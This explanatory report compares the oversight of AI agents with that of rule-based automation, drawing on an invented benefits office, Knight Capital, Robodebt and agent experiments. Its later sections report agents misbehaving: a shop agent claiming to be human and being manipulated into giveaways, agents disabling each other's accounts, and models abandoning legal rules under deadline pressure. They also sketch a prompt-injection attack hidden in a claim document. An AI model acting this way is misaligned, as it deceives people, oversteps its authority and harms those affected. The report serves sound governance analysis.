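# Overseeing autonomous AI agents and AI-augmented work: how both differ from overseeing conventional automation

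## Rule-based automation, decision support, augmented work and agents

Organisations have handed parts of their work to software for decades. For most of that time, the software either followed rules that people had written or gave people information to help them decide. Large language models, which are statistical models trained on vast amounts of text, now also allow employees to produce work together with AI tools. They also make possible AI agents that can plan a task and carry it out in other computer systems.

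Human oversight means people's ability to understand, monitor, correct and stop a system, and their use of that ability. How much oversight a system needs, and when, depends on how people and software divide the work: who chooses the steps, who acts, and whether the software's output goes through a person before it takes effect.

### One office, four arrangements

Take an invented example, a benefits office that handles 1,000 claims a day. The office could run in any of four ways.

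It could use a script that compares each claimant's declared income with a threshold set by officials and stops the payment if the income is higher. This is conventional automation, software that follows steps and rules people wrote in advance. The same figures always give the same result, and nobody looks at the case before the payment stops.

Alternatively, a statistical model could give each claim a risk score, and a caseworker could see the score and decide what to do. Decision support gives a person a score, ranking or recommendation but does not act on it. A high score affects the claimant only if the caseworker acts on it. That protection is weaker than it looks if the caseworker accepts the scores out of habit. Automation bias is this tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

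In a third version, an assistant reads the file and drafts the decision, with reasons, and the caseworker corrects and signs it. She and the assistant form an augmented system, meaning a person and an AI tool that do a task together and are judged as one unit. They have to be judged together because a bad decision letter may come from a poor draft, a hurried check or both, and testing the assistant alone would miss the hurried check. Over time, this arrangement may also cause deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool. A caseworker who has signed drafts for two years may find that she can no longer write a decision herself.

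Finally, the invented office could give the work to an agent, an AI system that uses tools and plans and takes several steps towards a goal with limited human involvement. The agent requests missing documents, updates the claims record and issues the payment. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, give the example of travel, where a generative AI tool can write an itinerary, while an agent can also make the bookings and check them against the traveller's other plans.

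| Arrangement | Who chooses the steps | Who acts | Does a person stand between output and effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional automation (income script) | The people who wrote the rules | The software | No |
| Decision support (risk score) | The caseworker | The caseworker | Yes |
| Augmented system (drafting assistant) | The caseworker and the tool together | The caseworker, who signs | Yes |
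| Agent (documents, records, payments) | The agent, within its instructions | The agent | Only where the office requires it |

The script and the agent both act without a caseworker, but they differ in who chose the steps. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its 2026 Tech Futures report on agentic AI that traditional software typically follows a fixed way to solve a problem, whereas an agent might generate different ways to reach the same goal. An official can read the income script and know what it will do to a claim, but reading the agent's instructions gives her a much less precise idea of what it will do.

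The EU's AI Act draws roughly the same line. Recital 12 says that the term "AI system" should not cover software that runs on rules defined only by people, and that the capability to infer is a key characteristic of AI. Article 3 defines AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The income script in the invented office would therefore fall outside the Act, however much harm a wrong threshold did. Whether the risk score is covered would depend on how it was made. A model that learned its weights from past claims infers, but a points table that officials drew up by hand looks much more like the script.

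The Act also distinguishes between providers and deployers, in wording set out by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Broadly, the provider supplies the system and the deployer uses it under its own authority. If the invented office buys its drafting assistant from a software company, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. An office that commissions an AI system and puts it into service under its own name also counts as a provider.

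"Augmentation" can also mean altering the body, and the two senses are easy to confuse because both raise ethical questions. *Human by Design* (Oertelt et al., Technology and Society, 2017) defines human augmentation as a deliberate intervention in the body, lasting or reversible, that changes or extends what a person can normally do. Its examples include cosmetic surgery, drugs, gene therapy, neural implants and prosthetics. The caseworker with a drafting assistant is augmented only in the workplace sense, and she can close the program at the end of the day, which someone with a neural implant cannot do. Workplace tools are the main concern here, but some of the ethical guidance for devices in or on the body also applies to them. In both cases the safeguard is an ethical review, in which people outside the project team make a structured judgement about whether an organisation should use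 a system, and on what conditions.

### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides an agent into components, and the agent in the invented office would have all of them.

The model, usually a language model, interprets its input and selects the next action. Its training normally enables it to plan, meaning that it can output a series of steps for a task. Instructions in ordinary language set its role and limits, such as which eligibility rules apply and whom it may contact. Memory stores information from earlier in the task or from previous sessions, such as a note that a claimant has already sent a payslip. Tools connect the model to other systems. The invented agent has one tool to send document requests, one to edit the claims record and one to issue payments. Protocols are the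 standard formats agents use to communicate with tools and with each other.

These parts work in a loop. The model receives its instructions and a claim, and outputs a first step, such as opening the claimant's record. The surrounding software runs that step and returns the result to the model. The record contains no payslip, so the model next outputs a request for one. When the payslip arrives, the model compares it with the declared income, calls a tool to update the record, and then calls another to pay the claim. Nobody specified this sequence in advance, and the agent would have skipped the request if the record had already contained a payslip.

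*Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) defines an agent by this loop of reasoning, acting and observing. By this definition, a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model has a great deal once a developer puts it in a loop and lets it write to a database. To judge how much oversight a system needs, a manager therefore has to find out which tools the model can call and whether anything interrupts the loop, neither of which she can tell from the model's name.

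Two further components are meant to keep the agent safe and reliable. Logs record its actions, decisions and interactions, so that someone can later reconstruct why a payment went out. Controls limit what it can do, and IMDA identifies three types as most relevant to agents. Access controls restrict what the agent may see, use or change. A common standard for setting them is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its current task needs. Guardrails check the agent's behaviour before, during or after an action, for example to catch an unsafe instruction. Human approvals require the agent to wait at certain steps, called approval points, for a person to accept, change or refuse its proposed action. The invented office might require one before every payment above a certain sum.

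### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA separates how much an agent can do from how freely it decides. People often mean both when they describe an agent as more or less "autonomous".

An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. An agent may work only in a sandbox, an enclosed environment from which it cannot affect anything else, or it may have access to the organisation's internal databases or to outside services. Its permissions matter as much as its access, since an agent that can only read a record cannot corrupt it. Some agents have a whole computer and browser as their main tool and can take any action that a person could take with a mouse and keyboard. If the invented office replaced its agent's three narrow tools with a browser, the action-space would grow enormously even if the agent's instructions stayed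 the same.

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. It depends on the agent's instructions and on human involvement. An agent told to use its own judgement has many more decisions to make than one that must follow a detailed operating procedure. Human involvement ranges from approving every action to only observing, and several published schemes divide this range into levels.

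An agent can rank high on one scale and low on the other. IMDA gives the example of a software engineering agent. One version can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change files or reach external systems, so it has high autonomy and a small action-space. Another can browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve each step or a fixed procedure sets the order, so it has a large action-space and low autonomy. The World Economic Forum (2025), which uses "authority" for much the same idea as action-space, rates a robot vacuum cleaner as low in authority and medium in autonomy. The vacuum finds its own way round the room but can only clean.

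In the invented benefits office, the same separation gives managers two ways to limit the agent. They could let it investigate claims freely but take away the payment tool, or leave it the tool and require a caseworker to approve each step. The first agent may reach a wrong conclusion about a claim but cannot pay anyone, while the second could pay the wrong person if the caseworker misses the error. An assessment that rated both agents "medium risk" would hide this difference. The World Economic Forum makes the broader point that an organisation chooses both quantities, and that neither is an inherent property of a system.

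### Why the boundaries blur

The four versions of the invented office are tidier than real workplaces. According to IMDA, most agents that businesses use are hybrids, which combine fixed rules with some autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in live or pilot use. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One of these systems helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent works by itself within each stage, but it cannot reorder the stages or add a fourth. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, in a sandbox with rigorous automated checks on the results.

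In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The survey also found that systems for outside customers typically assist an expert, who checks the output at the end. In one case, the agent recommends a fix and an engineer carries it out. The industry calls that system an agent, but by the three tests of who chooses, who acts and who stands in between, it is closer to decision support or augmented work.

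These figures should be read with care because the interviews began with the researchers' own professional contacts, the survey drew heavily on people around agent-building events and courses, and companies chose whether to take part. The data cover April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each design is. The figures are good evidence that teams deliberately limited their agents to make them more reliable, but they can't reliably predict how many teams will still do so as models improve.

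Osmond and Jego reject the idea that the four arrangements are points on a range, which the free mixing of rules and autonomy seems to suggest. They argue that regulators who speak of "varying levels of autonomy", the phrase in the EU's AI Act, mistake a change of structure for a change of degree, because a system either produces one output and stops or runs in a loop with tools. They are right about that threshold. A risk score does not become an agent by becoming more accurate, but an organisation that connects a model to its payment system has made a change in kind. Past the threshold, their argument is less convincing. An agent that waits for approval at every step and an agent that nobody watches can run the same loop, yet the difference matters a great deal to a claimant. The mechanisms that Osmond and Jego want regulators to look at, such as system prompts, permissions and sandboxing,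 can also be tightened or loosened by degrees.

There is no agreed definition of "agent", as IMDA acknowledges at the start of its framework. Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Raji and Bashir found the term still unsettled across 21 peer-reviewed papers on the governance of agentic AI. Some of the disagreement is about how simple an agent can be. Software agents long predate language models, and the ICO gives automatic stock ordering as an example of one. The ICO has also seen companies use the term "AI agent" for chatbots that aren't connected to any external tool.

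Sources also disagree on whether "agentic AI" requires more than one agent. The OECD compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). Its accompanying post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, defines an "AI agent" as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, and says "agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it over longer periods. IMDA uses "agentic AI" for systems with one agent or many. Osmond and Jego criticise the European Data Protection Supervisor for reserving the term for systems in which one agent coordinates others, arguing that a single model with tools and a goal already acts autonomously.

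The choice of term affects which systems a policy covers. Suppose the invented benefits office required a risk assessment for all "agentic AI" and used the term in its narrower sense. Its single agent, which can change records and send out money on 1,000 claims a day, would not need one.

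## How conventional automation is overseen, and how that fails

Conventional automation is predictable, so engineers and auditors have been able to build a standard procedure for overseeing it. The procedure can fail if an organisation skips a step, or if every step goes well but the rule being automated is wrong.

### From written rule to appeal

For the income script, officials in the invented benefits office first write a specification, which states what the script must do in every case they can foresee. "Stop the payment if income is too high" is too vague. They have to decide which income counts and over what period, what happens when a figure is missing, and which claimants the script should leave alone.

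Testers then check the script against the specification, and they can write down the right answers beforehand. If the threshold is €400 a week, they might try €399.99, €400.00, €400.01 and a blank. Passing these tests shows that the script follows the rule, but it is no evidence that the rule is lawful or sensible, and more tests of the same kind would not change that.

A colleague who did not write the code reviews the results and approves the release. Every later change to the script, however small, goes through the same steps. The office records which version ran on which day, and it needs that record to tell a claimant which rule stopped her payment in March.

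Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so auditors also redo a sample of real decisions by hand. Suppose the script gets 10 of the day's 1,000 claims wrong. A random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including any of the 10, and the auditors would have to redo about 260 claims for a 95% chance. But a fixed rule repeats its mistakes, so a single wrong decision can lead auditors to every other claim with the same features.

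Finally, claimants can contest the result. A claimant knows things about her income that her file may not show, so appeals can catch errors that testers and auditors missed, but only if she knows that software made the decision and roughly how. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which investigated an Australian debt-recovery programme, recommended that departments explain their automated decisions online in plain language, give people a clear path to review, and make the business rules available for independent experts to examine.

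### How US banks check their models

When a model estimates a borrower's chance of default, testers can't simply compare its output with a specification, because no specification lists the right answer for each case. US regulators addressed this problem in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7.

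The regulators were concerned that a model might contain errors, or that staff might misuse a sound model, for example by applying it to a market it was not designed for. Their main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. Such people need incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch has little incentive to find fault with it, and even a skilled junior analyst has little influence if managers can ignore her.

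Validation has three parts under this guidance. Validators assess the model's conceptual soundness by examining its theory, assumptions and data. They monitor it in use, checking that its inputs are still accurate, that only approved people can alter its code and that the bank logs every change. They also compare its forecasts with what happened, preferably over a period whose data the developers did not use. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank has to find out whether the model omits something important or chance could explain the gap.

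The regulators also wanted banks to study overrides, the cases in which staff set the model's output aside. A high override rate is often a sign that the model needs revision, but a low rate could mean either that the model is good or that staff have stopped questioning it. The Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out that people are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, so a bank cannot rely on users to report faults.

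These duties also cover models that a bank buys. If a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank has to rely more on varying the inputs to see how the output changes, and on comparing the model with alternatives. The bank also keeps an inventory of all its models, and internal auditors check that the validators are doing their job.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but gives banks more freedom in applying them. In 2011 the regulators wanted banks to review each model at least once a year, but they now let the frequency depend on the model and its purpose. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that a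 bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, describing such models in footnote 3 of the official text as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that issued the same guidance to national banks, repeats the exclusion among its highlights. The same footnote makes each bank's own risk management and governance responsible for determining suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover, so the exclusion does not permit banks to run agents without controls. The OCC also said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". In July 2026, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management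 Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic and any rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If the invented benefits office were a bank, its risk score would probably count as a model. The guidance would not cover its income script, which is too simple, its agent, which is too new, or its drafting assistant.

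### When a score counts as a decision

Model risk management mainly protects the bank. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies now define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and applicants rejected by a faulty model have no part in the process. European data protection law, by contrast, gives applicants rights.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest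 the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The income script in the invented office clearly falls under Article 22, because it stops a payment before anyone looks at the case. The office would probably need a law that authorised the script and protected claimants. The risk score seems to fall outside Article 22, since a caseworker makes the decision. But if a human decision were always enough, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who agrees with every score.

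The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a similar gap in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, treating the rest as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

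The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that a narrower reading would leave the applicant without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe one and the lender would generally not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

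The ruling concerned a score that one company calculated and another used, so it fits the invented benefits office best if an outside supplier produces the risk scores. The Court did not set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong. To judge how strongly its caseworkers rely on the score, the office would have to count how often they depart from it, which is the same record of overrides that US regulators wanted from banks. If caseworkers follow the score in 990 of 1,000 claims, the office will find it hard to argue that they make the decisions.

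### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software built up unwanted share positions for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million on them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the cause was a mistake in installing an update (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

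The software was a router that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the router's servers. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg.

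In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The new code was supposed to replace the old, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure at Knight required a second technician to do so.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. Orders that reached the eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares.

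Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. Senior employees saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits or raise an alarm. During the incident, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

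Some of the weaknesses were visible earlier. In 2011, Knight's compliance staff assessed its controls mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, one trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault but did not consider whether its systems could send other erroneous orders.

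According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them, but the account is detailed and it is hard to dispute that the check was missing. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the agency's first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

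### Robodebt and the averaging rule

Knight's software malfunctioned, but the main fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme was the rule that officials had chosen. Software that applied that rule perfectly would still have produced false debts.

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to look for people who had received too much social security. In a method called income averaging, the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period under review and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

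Suppose a claimant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half, she earns nothing and claims benefits, truthfully reporting no income for those 13 fortnights. The system divides her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Her reports therefore look false, and the government may demand money back unless she supplies further evidence.

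In *Prygodicz*, a class action over the scheme, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) puts the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Many people who objected to the settlement described hardship and severe distress. One mother told the court that her son took his own life after the government demanded a debt she said he did not owe.

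The judge thought the flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Comparing the software's results with payslips from people with irregular earnings would have revealed it, as would a serious legal review before the launch, but testing the software against its specification would not.

Appeals did not make up for this. Many of the people affected were poorly equipped to challenge a debt and had far less information than the government. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's report by Australia's financial regulator, the Commission found that the ombudsman, the privacy regulator, the body that coordinates government legal work and the appeals tribunal had all failed to hinder the scheme. It had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but ran for almost three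 more years. The Commission recommended a system for alerting the department's head to significant tribunal decisions. Without one, a successful appeal corrects one person's debt but leaves the rule in place for everyone else.

Judgments of the officials' conduct grew harsher as more evidence emerged. In 2021 the judge saw little in the material before him to show that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. By 2023 the Commission had far more evidence, with over 958,000 documents produced by the government, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Commission found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and breached social security law, and it described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. It called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of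 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when he received the report.

The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid a further A$112 million under the original settlement. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The broadcaster SBS reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share it.

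Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division that could have been done in a spreadsheet. This made the rule easy to inspect, but it didn't reduce the number of people the scheme reached or the sums it claimed from them. An organisation that decides how closely to oversee a system by how sophisticated its software is would have given Robodebt very little attention.

### Four assumptions behind these methods

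The methods used to oversee scripts and scores depend on four assumptions. These hold well enough for most conventional automation, but all four are less reliable for agents.

**People can list the system's behaviour in advance.** Testers need such a list to write down the correct outputs before they run the software. The list can be incomplete even when the software follows fixed rules. At Knight, nobody had considered what Power Peg would do if it ran again. Nobody can write a complete list for an agent that chooses its own steps.

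**Each decision is a bounded event.** Auditors sample individual decisions and claimants appeal against individual letters, which works if each decision has clear inputs and a clear result. At Knight, the harm came from the accumulation of orders, and a reviewer who examined them one at a time might have found most of them unremarkable. An agent's task can likewise consist of many linked actions that each look reasonable alone.

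**The system stays the same between releases.** An approval means little unless the version that runs is the one people tested. Change control is meant to ensure this, and Knight's eighth server is an example of what can happen without it. An agent's behaviour can change when its provider updates the model or when new material is added to its memory, even if the organisation using it has released nothing.

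**In conventional automation, a person or a fixed rule stands between the system's output and its effect.** This gives little protection if the caseworker follows every score or the rule is unlawful. An AI agent's output can itself be the command that sends a payment, with no check in between unless the office adds one.

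## Why the same oversight is not enough for agents

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* says agents differ from earlier forms of automation because they operate across several systems, interact directly with other agents and carry out multi-step tasks without continuous human oversight. These differences weaken all four assumptions behind the older methods, though not equally.

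### An agent runs a shop

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and tools for searching the web, keeping notes, setting prices and messaging customers and suppliers. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler.

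Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for sensitive items, but it lost money. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Staff talked it into handing out discount codes. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Around 1 April it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods in a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered this. A tester could have planned checks on prices and stock levels, but would hardly have anticipated that Claudius would claim to be a person.

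Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the next phase, in which the company upgraded Claudius to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The company also gave Claudius software for tracking customers, a display of what each item had cost, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its manager. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80% after the manager arrived, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them was more useful. Even so, neither agent objected to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee told them about the law.

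The *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom in late 2025. According to Joanna Stern's account, which the newspaper To Vima republished, nearly 70 journalists could message Claudius. One persuaded it to declare a free-for-all after more than 140 messages. Another cited an invented company rule, and Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) attributes these losses to the improved system, but Stern's account places them in the first week, when Claudius still ran on Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 4.5 and the manager then took over and held prices until a reporter produced forged board papers suspending the manager's powers, after which everything was free again.

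Project Vend is a case study, useful as evidence of the kinds of failure that occur when an agent works for weeks among people who want things from it. It does not support an estimate of how often agents fail, because many of the customers were trying to break the system, the model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude, and Anthropic kept changing several things at once.

### Steps chosen at run time

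The agent in the invented benefits office has three tools, so over 20 steps it could make about 3.5 billion different sequences of tool calls, even without counting differences in what it writes in each request. It would never produce most of these sequences, but testers cannot tell beforehand which ones it will produce. IMDA warns that an agent may call a tool that doesn't exist, choose the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) consider many existing evaluation practices ill-suited to systems that act over time and pursue open-ended goals.

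A computer executes the rules in a script as steps. If the office writes its rules into an agent's instructions to try to recover some certainty, they become text that influences the model's output along with everything else the model reads. Experiments published in August 2026 measured how much difference this makes.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant in a simulated workplace chat. Ten were open-weights models, which organisations can run and adapt themselves, and the others were Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The assistant's instructions told it to save money and get goods quickly, and also mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. An employee then asked it to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. Three suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100 but lacked an environmental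 certificate. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800, took longer and offered lower quality. The researchers counted an answer as compliant if it recommended a certified supplier.

Okamoto and colleagues varied how firmly the instructions stated the regulation and what they said about fines, and ran each combination 25 times. When the instructions said that the state "requires" certified suppliers and did not mention a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine would be $2,400, about the same as the extra cost of complying, Gemini's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma's from 100% to 48%. Economists have observed a similar effect in people, who may treat a fine as a price. The researchers say in their introduction that information about penalties reduced compliance substantially in all the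 models, but with this wording five of the twelve stayed at 100%.

The 34% figure also means that the same request, with the same rule and suppliers, led to different recommendations on different runs, which cannot happen with the income script.

Pressure from inside the company had larger effects. When the regulation was stated more neutrally, a manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine level. When the employee cited an urgent deadline and the stated fine was small, no model complied more than 9% of the time. The researchers then added an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked. Under deadline pressure, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100% compliance, and three models stayed at zero.

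Averaged over all wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. That range makes the models look less compliant than they were, because in a third of the combinations the instructions said that certification was not mandatory. The assistant could only recommend a supplier, not buy anything, which makes it closer to decision support than to an agent. Each combination had at most 25 usable runs, so a single percentage could easily be ten points off in either direction. But the drop in compliance under deadline pressure is far too large for chance to explain, which matters because benefits offices have urgent cases every day.

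### Decisions spread over tools and other agents

Suppose the invented office divides its agent into three: one gathers documents, one calculates income and one pays. A claimant appeals because she received too little. The gathering agent had attached another person's payslip to her file. The calculating agent worked correctly from that payslip, and the paying agent used the figure it was given. An auditor who samples payments will see a valid instruction and a matching amount, and will have to trace the claim back through three sets of records to find the error.

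*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares types of system by whether an investigator could reconstruct a decision afterwards. It lists six things a record should contain, including the logic of the decision, its context and any human override. Solozobov judges that rule-based systems supply five of the six because of how they are built, and that agentic systems supply none because decisions, evidence and responsibility are scattered. These scores are one independent researcher's analysis using a scheme he designed, and he did not measure working systems. Zero also seems too harsh for a single agent with good logs. Still, agentic decisions are plausibly harder to reconstruct than rule-based ones, and the payslip example suggests why.

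Harm can also arise between agents that each follow their instructions. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same model to translate the same program, each into a different language, without mentioning the other copies. The agents treated each other's work as sabotage, disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Testing any one of these agents alone would have shown only that it could translate competently. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* says that current risk management frameworks are not equipped for such interactions.

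### Small errors in long tasks

A task with many steps can fail often even if each step is reliable. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Suppose the invented office's agent takes 20 steps per claim and gets 99% of steps right. All 20 steps succeed in 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of claims, so about 180 of the day's 1,000 claims contain an error. At 99.9% per step, about 20 claims do. To reduce that to ten, the agent could make at most about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

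Not every such error changes a payment, and the agent may notice some of them. If it corrected half its mistakes, the error rate per step would fall to 0.5%, and about 95 claims would still contain an error. Okamoto and colleagues found that when a user asked the assistant to double-check its answer, many of the non-compliant recommendations became compliant. However, compliant answers stayed compliant only 80% to 100% of the time, and one model, GLM 4.7 Flash, changed some compliant answers to non-compliant ones while its violations persisted. If double-checking introduced mistakes into 5% of the invented office's correct claims, it would add about 45 new errors.

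The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Errors often cascade, as when an agent misreads an income figure and then uses it in every later step. Cascading makes each affected claim worse, but it doesn't change the number of claims with at least one error, which depends only on the first mistake. Errors may also cluster in difficult claims. At 99% reliability the agent makes about 200 mistakes a day. If they fell five to a claim, they would affect only 40 claims, probably mostly those of people with complicated circumstances.

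Errors in different claims can also share a cause. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model independently gave a piece of work the same name. Agents this alike may well misread the same kind of payslip in the same way, so the invented office might have several weeks with few errors and then 300 wrong claims in a day. Similarity also limits how well one agent can check another. A checker that caught 90% of errors would reduce 180 faulty claims to 18, but one that shared the first agent's blind spots, as Claudius's manager did, would miss many more.

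### Behaviour that shifts between releases

Change control can't protect an organisation if a system's behaviour changes between releases. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act has gaps that matter for agents. They say it tacitly assumes that people can define a system's limits at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards.

Updating an agent's model can improve the agent, as the move from Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 did for Claudius, but tests on the old model are no longer good evidence about the new one. Changes in the agent's context, meaning all the text the model takes into account at a given moment, are harder to control because they happen during the work. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed in the newsroom because its context had filled up with instructions and conversation. In the purchasing experiments, adding one line about a manager's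 permission changed the recommendation, with no change to the software.

Some of that context comes from outsiders. While the invented agent is reading a claimant's letter, the letter partly determines what the agent does. This allows an attack called prompt injection, in which someone puts text in material that an agent will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a document attached to a claim might contain a hidden sentence telling the reader to approve the claim. The sentence would not affect the income script, which only compares two numbers, and it would make a caseworker who found it suspicious, but an agent might follow it. IMDA points out that tools make the consequences worse, since a manipulated agent can leak or alter data it can access.

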